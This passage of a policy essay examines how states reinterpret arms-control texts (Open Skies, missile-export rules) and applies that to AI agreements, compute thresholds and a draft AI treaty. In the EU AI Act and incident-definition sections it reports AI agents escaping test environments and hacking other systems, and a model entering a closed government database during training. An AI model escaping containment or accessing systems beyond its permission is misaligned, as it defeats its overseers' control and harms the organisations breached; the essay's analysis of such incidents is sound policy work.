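In 2017 the United States announced restrictions of its own, limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stops at two air bases that Russian crews used. Russia then reduced the number of its airfields open to American observation aircraft. Deep Cuts describes the American steps as reversible countermeasures. They met the legal conditions for countermeasures fairly well, because they concerned the same kind of obligation and Washington could lift them at any time. But the Russian Foreign Ministry listed them as violations. It said the American limit of 900 km over Hawaii had no basis in the treaty and that a correct calculation would have given at least 1,160 km. No court or panel could decide who had broken the treaty first, so each government could treat its own restrictions as lawful and the other's as breaches.

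The United States was slow to formally accuse Russia of a violation. From 2005 to 2017, the State Department expressed serious concerns about Russia's conduct in the public versions of its compliance reports, but it first found a violation in the 2018 report, eight years after Russia's first refusal at the Georgian border. Davis notes that the department acknowledges in the reports how hard it is to assess compliance. In September 2019, Russia also stopped part of a US-Canadian mission over a large military exercise. It cited air safety, a reason the treaty recognises, and offered a later date, which the observers turned down.

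On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty in six months, citing Russian violations. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. No other party had suggested that Russia's conduct was serious enough to endanger the treaty. The administration had already left the Iran nuclear deal and the INF Treaty, and it ignored conditions that Congress had written into law when it announced this exit. Russia's interpretations of the treaty probably gave the administration a public justification for a withdrawal that it had other reasons to make.

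European governments tried to preserve the treaty. The day after the announcement, twelve of them said they shared the concerns about Russia but would continue to implement the treaty. In October 2020 the remaining parties agreed on flights for 2021, and Russia moved its planned flights over the United States to Europe. But Russia also wanted legally binding promises that the Europeans would not pass images to the United States or close the airspace over American bases. On 22 December it demanded that they accept its draft on data security before 1 January 2021. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect that December.

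Russia's choices fit the prediction that states reinterpret agreements when they would lose a lot by leaving. Russia could have left the treaty at any time after 2010, but it would have lost its flights over Europe, where it flew most of its missions. After the United States left, Russia could no longer observe American territory, and it suspected that Washington could still observe Russian territory through NATO allies. Russia now had less to lose by leaving, and it withdrew.

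### How large drones came under a missile rule

Category I of the missile regime's control list covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. CSIS traces both figures to a Pentagon working group in 1983. The payload figure came from someone at an American weapons laboratory, who had estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear power was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The range came from a map of Korea, the most compact region where planners expected such missiles to spread.

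Members agree to apply "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports and may approve them only on "rare occasions". They review exports of less sensitive Category II items case by case. The guidelines completely ban only the export of Category I production facilities, and they leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. The regime does not cover manned aircraft.

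The thresholds fitted the missiles of the 1980s. Large surveillance drones later crossed both, although most are slow and, in the American view, poorly suited to delivering a nuclear weapon. The United States still sold some to France, Italy, Germany and Britain, all members, but refused to sell them to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

### Two years of proposals, then "national discretion"

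In 2017 the United States gave the other members a paper on relaxing the rule for drones. In March 2018 it proposed treating most drones with a maximum speed below 800 km per hour as Category II, while keeping the stricter rule for cruise missiles and faster aircraft. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, wrote in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that members had discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts and two full plenaries, as well as in other talks. Ford said that many members supported the proposal and that Washington had repeatedly revised it to meet objections. Ford blamed its failure on "foot-dragging by some" and hinted at Russia.

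On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that the president would "invoke our national discretion" to apply the same 800 km per hour threshold to American exports. The new policy covered the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, the best-known large American drones. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, added the policy to its regulations in January 2021. The White House called the change consistent with the guidelines and invited every other member to adopt it.

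Ford's legal argument rested on the word "presumption". He argued that exporters can overcome a presumption, as prosecutors overcome the presumption of innocence, and that otherwise it would be a ban. He thought most members had wrongly treated it as one. The United States had now determined that one group of drones overcame the presumption, though officials would still examine the buyer and purpose of every sale.

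Ford is right that the guidelines leave room for exports. But a prosecutor has to overcome the presumption of innocence with evidence about each defendant, whereas in its 2020 policy the United States declared the presumption against export overcome for a whole group of drones before anyone had applied to buy one. Officials would still review each sale, but under the Category II rules, which contain no presumption against these exports. The policy was also meant to open a large market, which is hard to reconcile with exports on "rare occasions".

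A government may prefer an agreed change to a right that others dispute, as Ford said. So the two years the United States spent seeking an amendment do not prove that the existing text ruled out what it wanted. Newspapers drew the same inference about Gorbachev at Reykjavik, and it is no more reliable here.

### From slow drones to missiles and fighter aircraft

President Biden went further in a memorandum on 3 January 2025, in his last weeks in office. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it took effect at once, although the government did not publish the full text. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), officials would have more flexibility to approve exports of Category I military missiles, drones and space rockets to "certain partners with strong export control systems". Earlier changes had loosened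 the policy only for drones. The presumption of refusal remained.

The same announcement excluded exports of "complete production facilities", which it defined as those with every capability needed to build a Category I system independently. The word "complete" does not appear in the guidelines' ban on production facilities. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) took this as an apparent narrowing of the ban, while CSIS read the announcement as leaving the ban in place. If the ban is narrower, an exporter could argue that a factory that makes every part of a missile except its guidance system is allowed. Members had agreed in 2009 to clarify what "production facilities" meant, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

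Stone and Catchpole reported in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that the September 2025 decision to treat large drones like manned fighters cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. The new reading had less support in the text than the 2020 reading. Ford had accepted that these drones belonged to Category I and argued about the presumption attached to it. By 2025 officials were applying the rules for fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover, even though its control list names drones. The department said its reviews would still consider proliferation risk.

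### Competition and precedent

American officials of both parties worried about competitors. American companies complained that China and Israel, which are not members of the regime, could sell large drones while the United States turned buyers away. Ford argued that this harmed non-proliferation too, because those exporters attached fewer conditions to their sales. He also criticised the fixed thresholds as outdated, a problem that compute thresholds share.

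The argument about competition is weaker than it looks. An official told Reuters in 2025 that the United States was "ceding that space to Turkey and China", but Turkey is a member of the regime and has accepted the same guidelines. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said in 2020 that a looser rule for large drones would not win back many customers because the market was moving towards smaller ones, which fall outside Category I (quoted in Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). However, the Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s shows there was still some demand for large drones.

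The critics worried mainly about precedent. Stohl warned that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had said in February 2018 that weaker rules for drones could later justify weaker rules for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies increasingly use those in ordinary operations too. Van Diepen was partly right, since the January 2025 guidance extended the flexibility to missiles. But the United States took that step itself, and the published accounts contain no example of another member citing the American readings to justify a missile sale.

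The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, accepted the 2025 change but urged officials to agree on strict non-proliferation terms with buyers. It wrote that competing with China in drone sales was not in itself a strategy.

### What the other members did

The public record contains little about how other governments reacted. The Business Recorder's *Russia says US plans to lift curbs on drone sales would hurt* (2020) reported that in June 2020, before the first decision, Russia's Foreign Ministry said the American plan would deal the Missile Technology Control Regime a severe blow. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reported that allied governments also objected, though apparently not in public.

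Russia said less after the decision. On 4 August 2020, eleven days later, its Foreign Ministry marked 25 years of Russian membership with a statement that the regime should keep a "purely technical nature". TASS's report on the statement, *Control of missile technologies must remain technical*, does not mention the American reading. Russia then chaired the regime in 2021 and 2022 and hosted its plenary in Sochi. NTI's chronology, which runs to 2024, records no joint response to the American reading at that plenary or the next two, and no member that formally adopted the same standard.

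There is even less evidence about 2025. Neither Kuramitsu nor Stone and Catchpole reported a protest by another member in September, but both accounts appeared within weeks of the decision. Stone and Catchpole did report that American allies in Europe and the Pacific were interested in buying the drones. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney had already advised Australian companies to apply for export licences that would test how far the January guidance went. The lack of public protest makes it easier for Washington to say that other governments accepted its reading, though they may have objected in the regime's closed meetings.

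### Why one case brought retaliation and the other did not

Open Skies was a binding treaty, so other governments could call a refused flight a breach and respond with legal remedies. The missile regime is a political arrangement, which left a member that objected to the drone exports with no treaty to suspend. It could still have protested or relaxed its own export controls.

The type of restriction probably mattered more. Russia added limits to a system of access, and each refusal hurt a specific state that had requested a flight. Georgia and the United States could respond by refusing Russia's flights. In the drone case, the United States removed a limit on its own exports, which gave friendly governments something to buy and rival exporters an excuse to do the same. Any harm would come later and fall mostly on countries near the buyers, many of which are not members, so the members best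 placed to object had the least reason to do so.

Retaliation achieved little in the Open Skies dispute. Russia made two small concessions, the temporary waiver of 2018 and the 505 km flight of 2020, but kept both readings. Members of the missile regime avoided a quarrel by not challenging the new readings, and the exemption for slow drones expanded to large drones in general within about five years.

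### Blocked amendment as a cause of rereading

A consensus rule stops a majority from loosening the text of an agreement, but it also makes necessary updates very hard. If each of the 34 other members of the missile regime had a 98 per cent chance of accepting an American proposal, and each decided independently, the chance that all would accept would be 0.98³⁴, or about 50 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be about 17 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another, but a single determined opponent can block any proposal. A state that expects its proposal to fail can keep following the old rule, withdraw from the agreement or reinterpret the rule.

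The events of 2020 suggest that the blocked amendment helped cause the reinterpretation. The United States sought consensus for more than two years, revised its proposal, and then adopted nearly the same speed limit for drones alone. Russia described a similar sequence, saying it limited flights over Kaliningrad only after failing to agree on restraint with the other parties. Reinterpretation can also happen without a blocked amendment, since the Reagan administration had not tried to amend the ABM Treaty before announcing its broad reading.

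The difficulty of amending the agreements does not fully explain the American decisions on drone exports. Kimball reports that drone manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier exports, and they would have continued whatever the plenary did. The published accounts of both changes in 2025 mention no new proposal to the other members beforehand. The United States had already reinterpreted the guidelines once with few visible consequences, so it had less reason to ask for the other members' consent again. In the Open Skies case, an amendment could have resolved the dispute at the Georgian border only by avoiding the question of who owned the land.

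## AI agreements and commitments in force by late 2026, and the words in them that can shift

The disputes over observation flights and drone exports were about agreements with detailed texts. The main understanding on AI between the United States and China is only a few sentences long, and each government published its own version.

### Two versions of the September understanding

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. On its last day, 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. That night the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments on AI, and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)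 reproduces both passages:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference over the date is minor and may come from translation. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

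The difference over the name could matter more. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. The State Council did not use it. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A future administration that did not want to report an accident could cite that ordinary meaning and argue that the channel covers only such systems. China would have a good answer, because the White House itself presented the term as a new name for AI. An American executive order of 29 September also told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?*

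After their May 2026 summit, the US and Chinese governments both used the phrase "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it, which Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). His statement would help Washington resist any later claim that the dialogue had created rules. The day Stan's article appeared, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and would also keep talking to the United States, Xinhua's Japanese service reported.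 In November another ministry spokesperson, asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to China News Service.

### What counts as an incident

Neither the US nor the Chinese government published a definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify which events to report, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

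People close to the talks have described at least three different tests. Stan reported that before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, later spoke of a serious incident involving a country's own models. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, referred to models that escape or get out of control.

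The same incident could be treated differently under each wording. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. The incident probably meets the Chinese commentary's test, because a model in training entered a government system without permission. Under Bessent's wording, officials could argue about whether it was serious. Under the national security test, the United States could reasonably have stayed silent, since the system belonged to an ally and held statistics.

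The text is so short that a government hardly needs to reinterpret it. It can decide privately that an event does not qualify, and the other government may never learn that there was a decision to make. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

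Yuyuan Tantian reported that the negotiators had little time in September and left specific problems for November. Its list of open questions included what makes a risk "major", which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it fails to report. In July, before the talks began, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to seek agreement on "some basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Neither government has published such a definition.

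### The November meeting in Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The two sides had already discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so both texts refer to a "next" exchange. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry for the date, and its spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. On 11 November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a planned dialogue in Shenzhen on testing methods and the alert channel. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it.

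Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Press accounts of the meeting do not mention a separate session of officials. Neither September text named the participants or set an agenda, so either government could claim that the presidents' conversation was the exchange or deny it.

The meeting produced two more undefined phrases. Trump told NBC that the two countries wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulations to control the technology. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions.

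The other phrase concerned military AI. Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later in the interview he spoke of launching a "major military operation". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes all three phrases. If a drone swarm chose its own targets during an operation that a general had approved, the first phrase would require a human to take part in each choice of target, while the third would require only the general's approval at the start. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

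In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower and clearer understanding, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement also had no means of verification, but it concerned one decision that both governments could recognise. The 2026 wording covers far more activity, and a government that wanted more freedom to act could adopt the loosest of Bessent's three versions without contradicting anything Washington had said in public.

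### The Council of Europe's convention

A more conventional treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, Britain and the European Union. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it.

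Unlike the Shenzhen understandings, the convention defines an AI system, and it does so by function, as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That wording should survive changes in technology better than the ABM Treaty's list of components did. But while the convention requires parties to protect human rights and democratic processes throughout an AI system's life, it leaves them considerable freedom in how they do so, and it does not cap training or model capabilities.

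Article 3, on scope, offers the easiest ways to avoid the convention's obligations. A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities must respect international law and democratic institutions. The article excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely.

The words "related to" could cover a great deal. Suppose a company trains a general model, sells it to the public and also supplies it to an intelligence agency. The government could argue that the whole training run was related to national security, or that only the agency's use of the model was. The first reading would remove much of the most advanced AI from the convention, because governments also want the best models for security work. That reading is hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to govern AI generally, but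 the text does not exclude it.

Trade agreements often let a state take measures that "it considers necessary" for its security, which gives the state's own judgement great weight. The AI convention lacks those words, so another party could contest a claim of national security. But no forum could hear the dispute unless the government making the claim agreed, because the convention directs parties to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The conference of the parties may recommend an interpretation but has no power under the convention to impose one.

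Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but they have a choice about other private companies. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". This flexibility helped countries with different legal systems to agree, but it means two parties can have different obligations under the same article, depending on what they declared.

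### When a test escapes the laboratory

Disputes inside one legal system can show how parties contest the meaning of AI terms, but they are not treaty practice. A legislature can change a statute, a court can settle its meaning, and a company can rewrite its own policy. States that disagree about a treaty often have none of these options.

The EU's 2024 AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The European Commission is nonetheless looking into tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked how the companies contain and test their models, and some lawyers were arguing that the research exemption put such tests outside the law, according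 to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. A company that meant to keep its agent in an isolated environment did not set up such a trial, even if the agent broke into another organisation's computers. On a literal reading, a badly contained test could therefore receive more favourable treatment than a deliberate and well-supervised test in the open, which legislators probably did not want.

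The Commission has a better argument, from another part of the Act, that duties begin before release. Developers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce serious risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would add little if duties began only on release. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treated a model's life as starting with its large initial training run. The companies can reply that a specific exclusion for unreleased models prevails over a general duty. Their case is stronger for a model they never released than for a new version of one already on sale in Europe.

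The Court of Justice of the European Union can eventually decide who is right, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A typical arms control treaty provides neither remedy, so the state that ran the test could keep asserting the exemption.

The Council of Europe's AI convention also exempts research, unless testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The exemption therefore depends on what the experiment could do to others, not on where the company meant to run it. A government would find it harder to fit an escaped agent into this exemption, although it could still argue about how much potential is enough.

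### Commitments with the details left for later

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

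For at least a month, a company can meet its commitment to hire an auditor before anyone has settled the standards the auditor should apply. Until then, each company may have to choose its own criteria. If the final standards follow what the companies already do, early practice will have set the meaning of the commitment. If the standards are stricter, a signatory could object that it never accepted them. Drafting in stages is sometimes sensible, especially when a technology changes quickly, but it means the parties commit themselves before they finish the hardest bargaining.

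In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in a public statement against the company in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

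Anthropic openly changed the text rather than reinterpreting it, and it needed nobody's consent because it had made the promise alone. An outsider who had relied on the old policy could criticise the company but could not hold it to the earlier wording. A state needs the other parties' agreement to remove a clause from a treaty, which makes reinterpreting the clause attractive. The word "unilateral" also matters, because a developer may be willing to stop if its rivals do, but not alone. An international agreement could answer that concern, but only if each party trusted the others to interpret the duty to stop in the same way.

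In November Anthropic applied another part of its policy early. The policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development, and either an observed or an expected acceleration can meet it. In an amended share-sale filing dated 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

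Anthropic was applying the policy as written, but the example still shows that a party can use its judgement to tighten a rule. A trigger based on expectation gives earlier warning than one based on observation, which may come too late if progress is fast, but it depends on a forecast that outsiders cannot easily check. The company may also have had a reason to err towards disclosure, because investors can sue over risks that a filing leaves out. A government with the same clause in a treaty might have the opposite incentive, and could postpone its duties by forecasting slower progress, sincerely or not.

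### A threshold overtaken by better methods

A compute threshold can become much less effective even while everyone agrees on its meaning. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This closes two of the easiest loopholes, because developers cannot leave integer arithmetic or post-training out of the count.

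On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan counted operations as the California law does, these models fall outside its definition of a frontier model without anyone disputing its wording, even though they are among the most capable in the world.

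Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about 3.3 years. If it fell to a quarter every year, that would take about 1.7 years. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which a training threshold does not count.

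The missile regime's fixed figures came to cover large drones that its drafters had not had in mind, and the United States reinterpreted the rule to export them. An outdated compute threshold, by contrast, covers too little, so developers and their governments have no need to reinterpret it. The parties that want to preserve the original level of protection must ask for a change, and under a consensus rule, any one government that benefits from the old number can block it.

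Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the capabilities that bring the strictest duties. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under this presumption but outside the Californian definition. The European Commission can update the threshold without a full amendment of the Act, and it can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds. Member states have given the Commission these powers, but the United States and China would be unlikely to give similar ones to an international body.

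Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. American officials similarly overestimated the yield of Soviet nuclear tests. An agreement that relied on outside estimates could therefore lead to false accusations, while one that relied on developers' own records would need a way for other parties to check them. Compute is still a useful measure. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and limiting it could restrict the largest training runs and the most ambitious research programmes. But any limit would soon need revising to remain a good proxy for capability.

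### Four kinds of vulnerable term

The terms that can shift fall into four kinds, and each has a precedent in arms control:

| Kind of term | Examples in AI texts | Earlier dispute |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Operations used in training | How to convert a seismic signal into kilotons |
| What is covered | "Super intelligence", "major military actions" | The ABM Treaty's "currently consisting of", the undefined nuclear explosion |
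| Who is exempt | National security work, research before release | Chemicals for "law enforcement" |
| What triggers a duty | An "incident", an expected acceleration | New missile defences "created in the future", which called for talks |

A dispute over counting is usually the easiest to investigate. A large training run leaves records, runs on identifiable chips and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors with access could check the figure. They would first need an agreed method, and much of the work on draft AI treaties has gone into counting rules.

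Disputes over what an agreement covers tend to become public, because a government that wants to build or sell something visible has to explain why the limit does not apply. Exemptions can remove a whole programme from an agreement, and they are harder to challenge because a state that invokes national security can withhold the facts needed to judge whether it was right to do so.

The weakest point of an incident channel is its triggers, the conditions that require a government to report. If a government decides that an accident was not serious enough to report, the other government receives no alert and has nothing to protest. It might find out months later from a company or a journalist, when the warning would no longer be useful.

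A party that loses an argument about one kind of term can also rely on another. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a precise definition of an incident, either could classify the project involved as military and refuse to discuss it. The definition would help only if the two governments also limited the exemption for military projects.

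## Draft AI treaties tested against a party that wants to reread them

The September 2026 understanding between Washington and Beijing does not define its main terms, but researchers have drafted agreements that define theirs at length. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons and precedents for each.

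The draft treaty is meant as an illustration. Its numbers are admitted guesses, and it leaves many details to unwritten annexes. No government has negotiated it, and diplomats would presumably close some of its gaps. It is still worth reading the draft as a hostile lawyer would, on behalf of a government that has joined the agreement, wants to train larger models than its partners expected, and needs an interpretation it can defend in public.

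### The limits and the rule for counting

The draft creates a coalition led by the United States and China, which are at first the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General whom the council appoints. The main limits are these:

| Activity | Limit | Consequence above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
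| A post-training run | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Advance report, monitoring and written approval |
| A group of AI chips | The capacity of 16 H100s | Declared site, open to inspection |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, share fast enough links or work together on a task, so a party can't escape the limit just by spreading them across several buildings. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate, they would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ in 73 days. A small unmonitored group of chips could therefore exceed that cap, although it could hardly exceed the main one.

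The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including pre-training (the first large run), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To count FLOP, a developer takes either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, because chips can work with shorter or longer numbers. Suppose a run performs 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers. A developer who treated each as half a 16-bit operation would report 0.8 × 10²⁴ and claim to be under the cap. Under the draft, the developer would have to use the raw total because it is higher. That total includes operations in any format, so integer arithmetic counts too.

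According to the draft's notes, numerical caps prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". One precedent they cite is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, although the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how to measure the yield of those tests. The draft is clearer than the nuclear test treaty about how to count each operation, but states could still dispute which operations belong to a run.

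### One training programme, counted three ways

A hypothetical developer spends 8 × 10²³ FLOP on pre-training a new model. It then improves the model by reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The updates take 0.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the attempts takes 3 × 10²³. The developer had already spent another 2 × 10²³ on producing synthetic data, in this case text that an existing model wrote for the new one to learn from during pre-training.

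Whether the draft bans this programme depends on which operations count, on whether pre-training and post-training are separate runs, and on which models the post-training cap covers. The figures are in units of 10²³ FLOP:

| Operations counted | Pre-training | Post-training | Separate runs, post-training cap on all models | Separate runs, post-training cap on older models only | One combined run |
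|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 8 | 0.5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (8.5) |
| Updates and attempts | 8 | 3.5 | Banned | Allowed | Banned (11.5) |
| Updates, attempts and synthetic data | 10 | 3.5 | Banned | Allowed | Banned (13.5) |

"Allowed" means only that the developer may apply for approval, since the programme exceeds 10²² FLOP under every way of counting. In the bottom row, pre-training comes to exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, and the ban applies only above that figure. So even a government that counted every operation could call the programme legal if it treated the two runs separately and applied the post-training cap only to older models.

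The attempts matter most, because they take six times as much computation as the updates. The case for counting them is strong, because the draft lists reinforcement learning as a kind of training, and a model cannot learn from attempts that nobody generated. The draft also lists self-play, in which a model generates its own training material by playing against itself. The hostile lawyer would reply that generating an attempt changes no parameters, so it is inference, the ordinary running of a model, and the draft sets no FLOP limit on inference. The lawyer could add that the draft includes "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models but leaves it out of the definition of a training run.

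Counting the attempts is the better reading, because they are part of the process that optimises the model. The case for counting synthetic data is weaker, because a different model may have written the text months earlier, perhaps for several projects, and the draft generally lets people keep running old models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) records a disagreement among specialists over whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and inference.

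### Whether the smaller cap covers new models

The draft defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training and, "in addition", all training of models created before the agreement. The phrase "in addition" would make little sense if the category contained only older models, so the post-training cap of 10²³ covers new models as well.

The drafters' notes support the opposite reading, that the cap "is meant to apply to" models created before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the drafters expected many of these to be openly available. Governments can't stop people from using such models, but they can try to stop large modifications.

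If governments adopted this text and kept such notes in their negotiating record, the Vienna rules would put the text first. The lawyer would have to show that the text is ambiguous or leads to a manifestly unreasonable result, and could try to show both. The lawyer could argue that the text is ambiguous because the definition of the cap gives older models as its only example. The literal reading also allows a developer to use 9 × 10²³ FLOP on pre-training alone, but not 5 × 10²³ on pre-training and 2 × 10²³ on post-training, although that total is smaller. A defender could answer that post-training may add more ability per operation, which would justify a stricter cap. That is probably enough to defend the literal reading, but the notes still give the lawyer a second text to argue from, as Agreed Statement D did in the ABM dispute.

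A developer could also avoid the smaller cap by relabelling post-training as pre-training. Under the draft, pre-training includes reinforcement learning that takes place before the model is adapted to a particular task or field. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²³ FLOP on ordinary pre-training and 3.5 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning that teaches general reasoning. The total of 8.5 × 10²³ is under the main cap if all of it counts as pre-training, but if the reinforcement learning counts as post-training, that portion is more than three times the smaller cap.

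### Many small runs

The caps apply to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A party may train with less than 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval. The lawyer could advise the developer to stop just short of that figure, save the model and continue training it in a new run. Two hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would add up to 1.8 × 10²⁴, well above the threshold for the ban, and no single run would need permission.

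The other parties would answer that a continuous project is one "computational process", however often the developer pauses it. They could also cite the article on research, which restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". But the lawyer could point out that the article on chips expressly forbids parties to break up a cluster to escape the limit on its size, while the article on training has no such rule for runs. Supporters of the broad reading of the ABM Treaty made the same kind of argument when they noted that some of its provisions mentioned testing and others did not.

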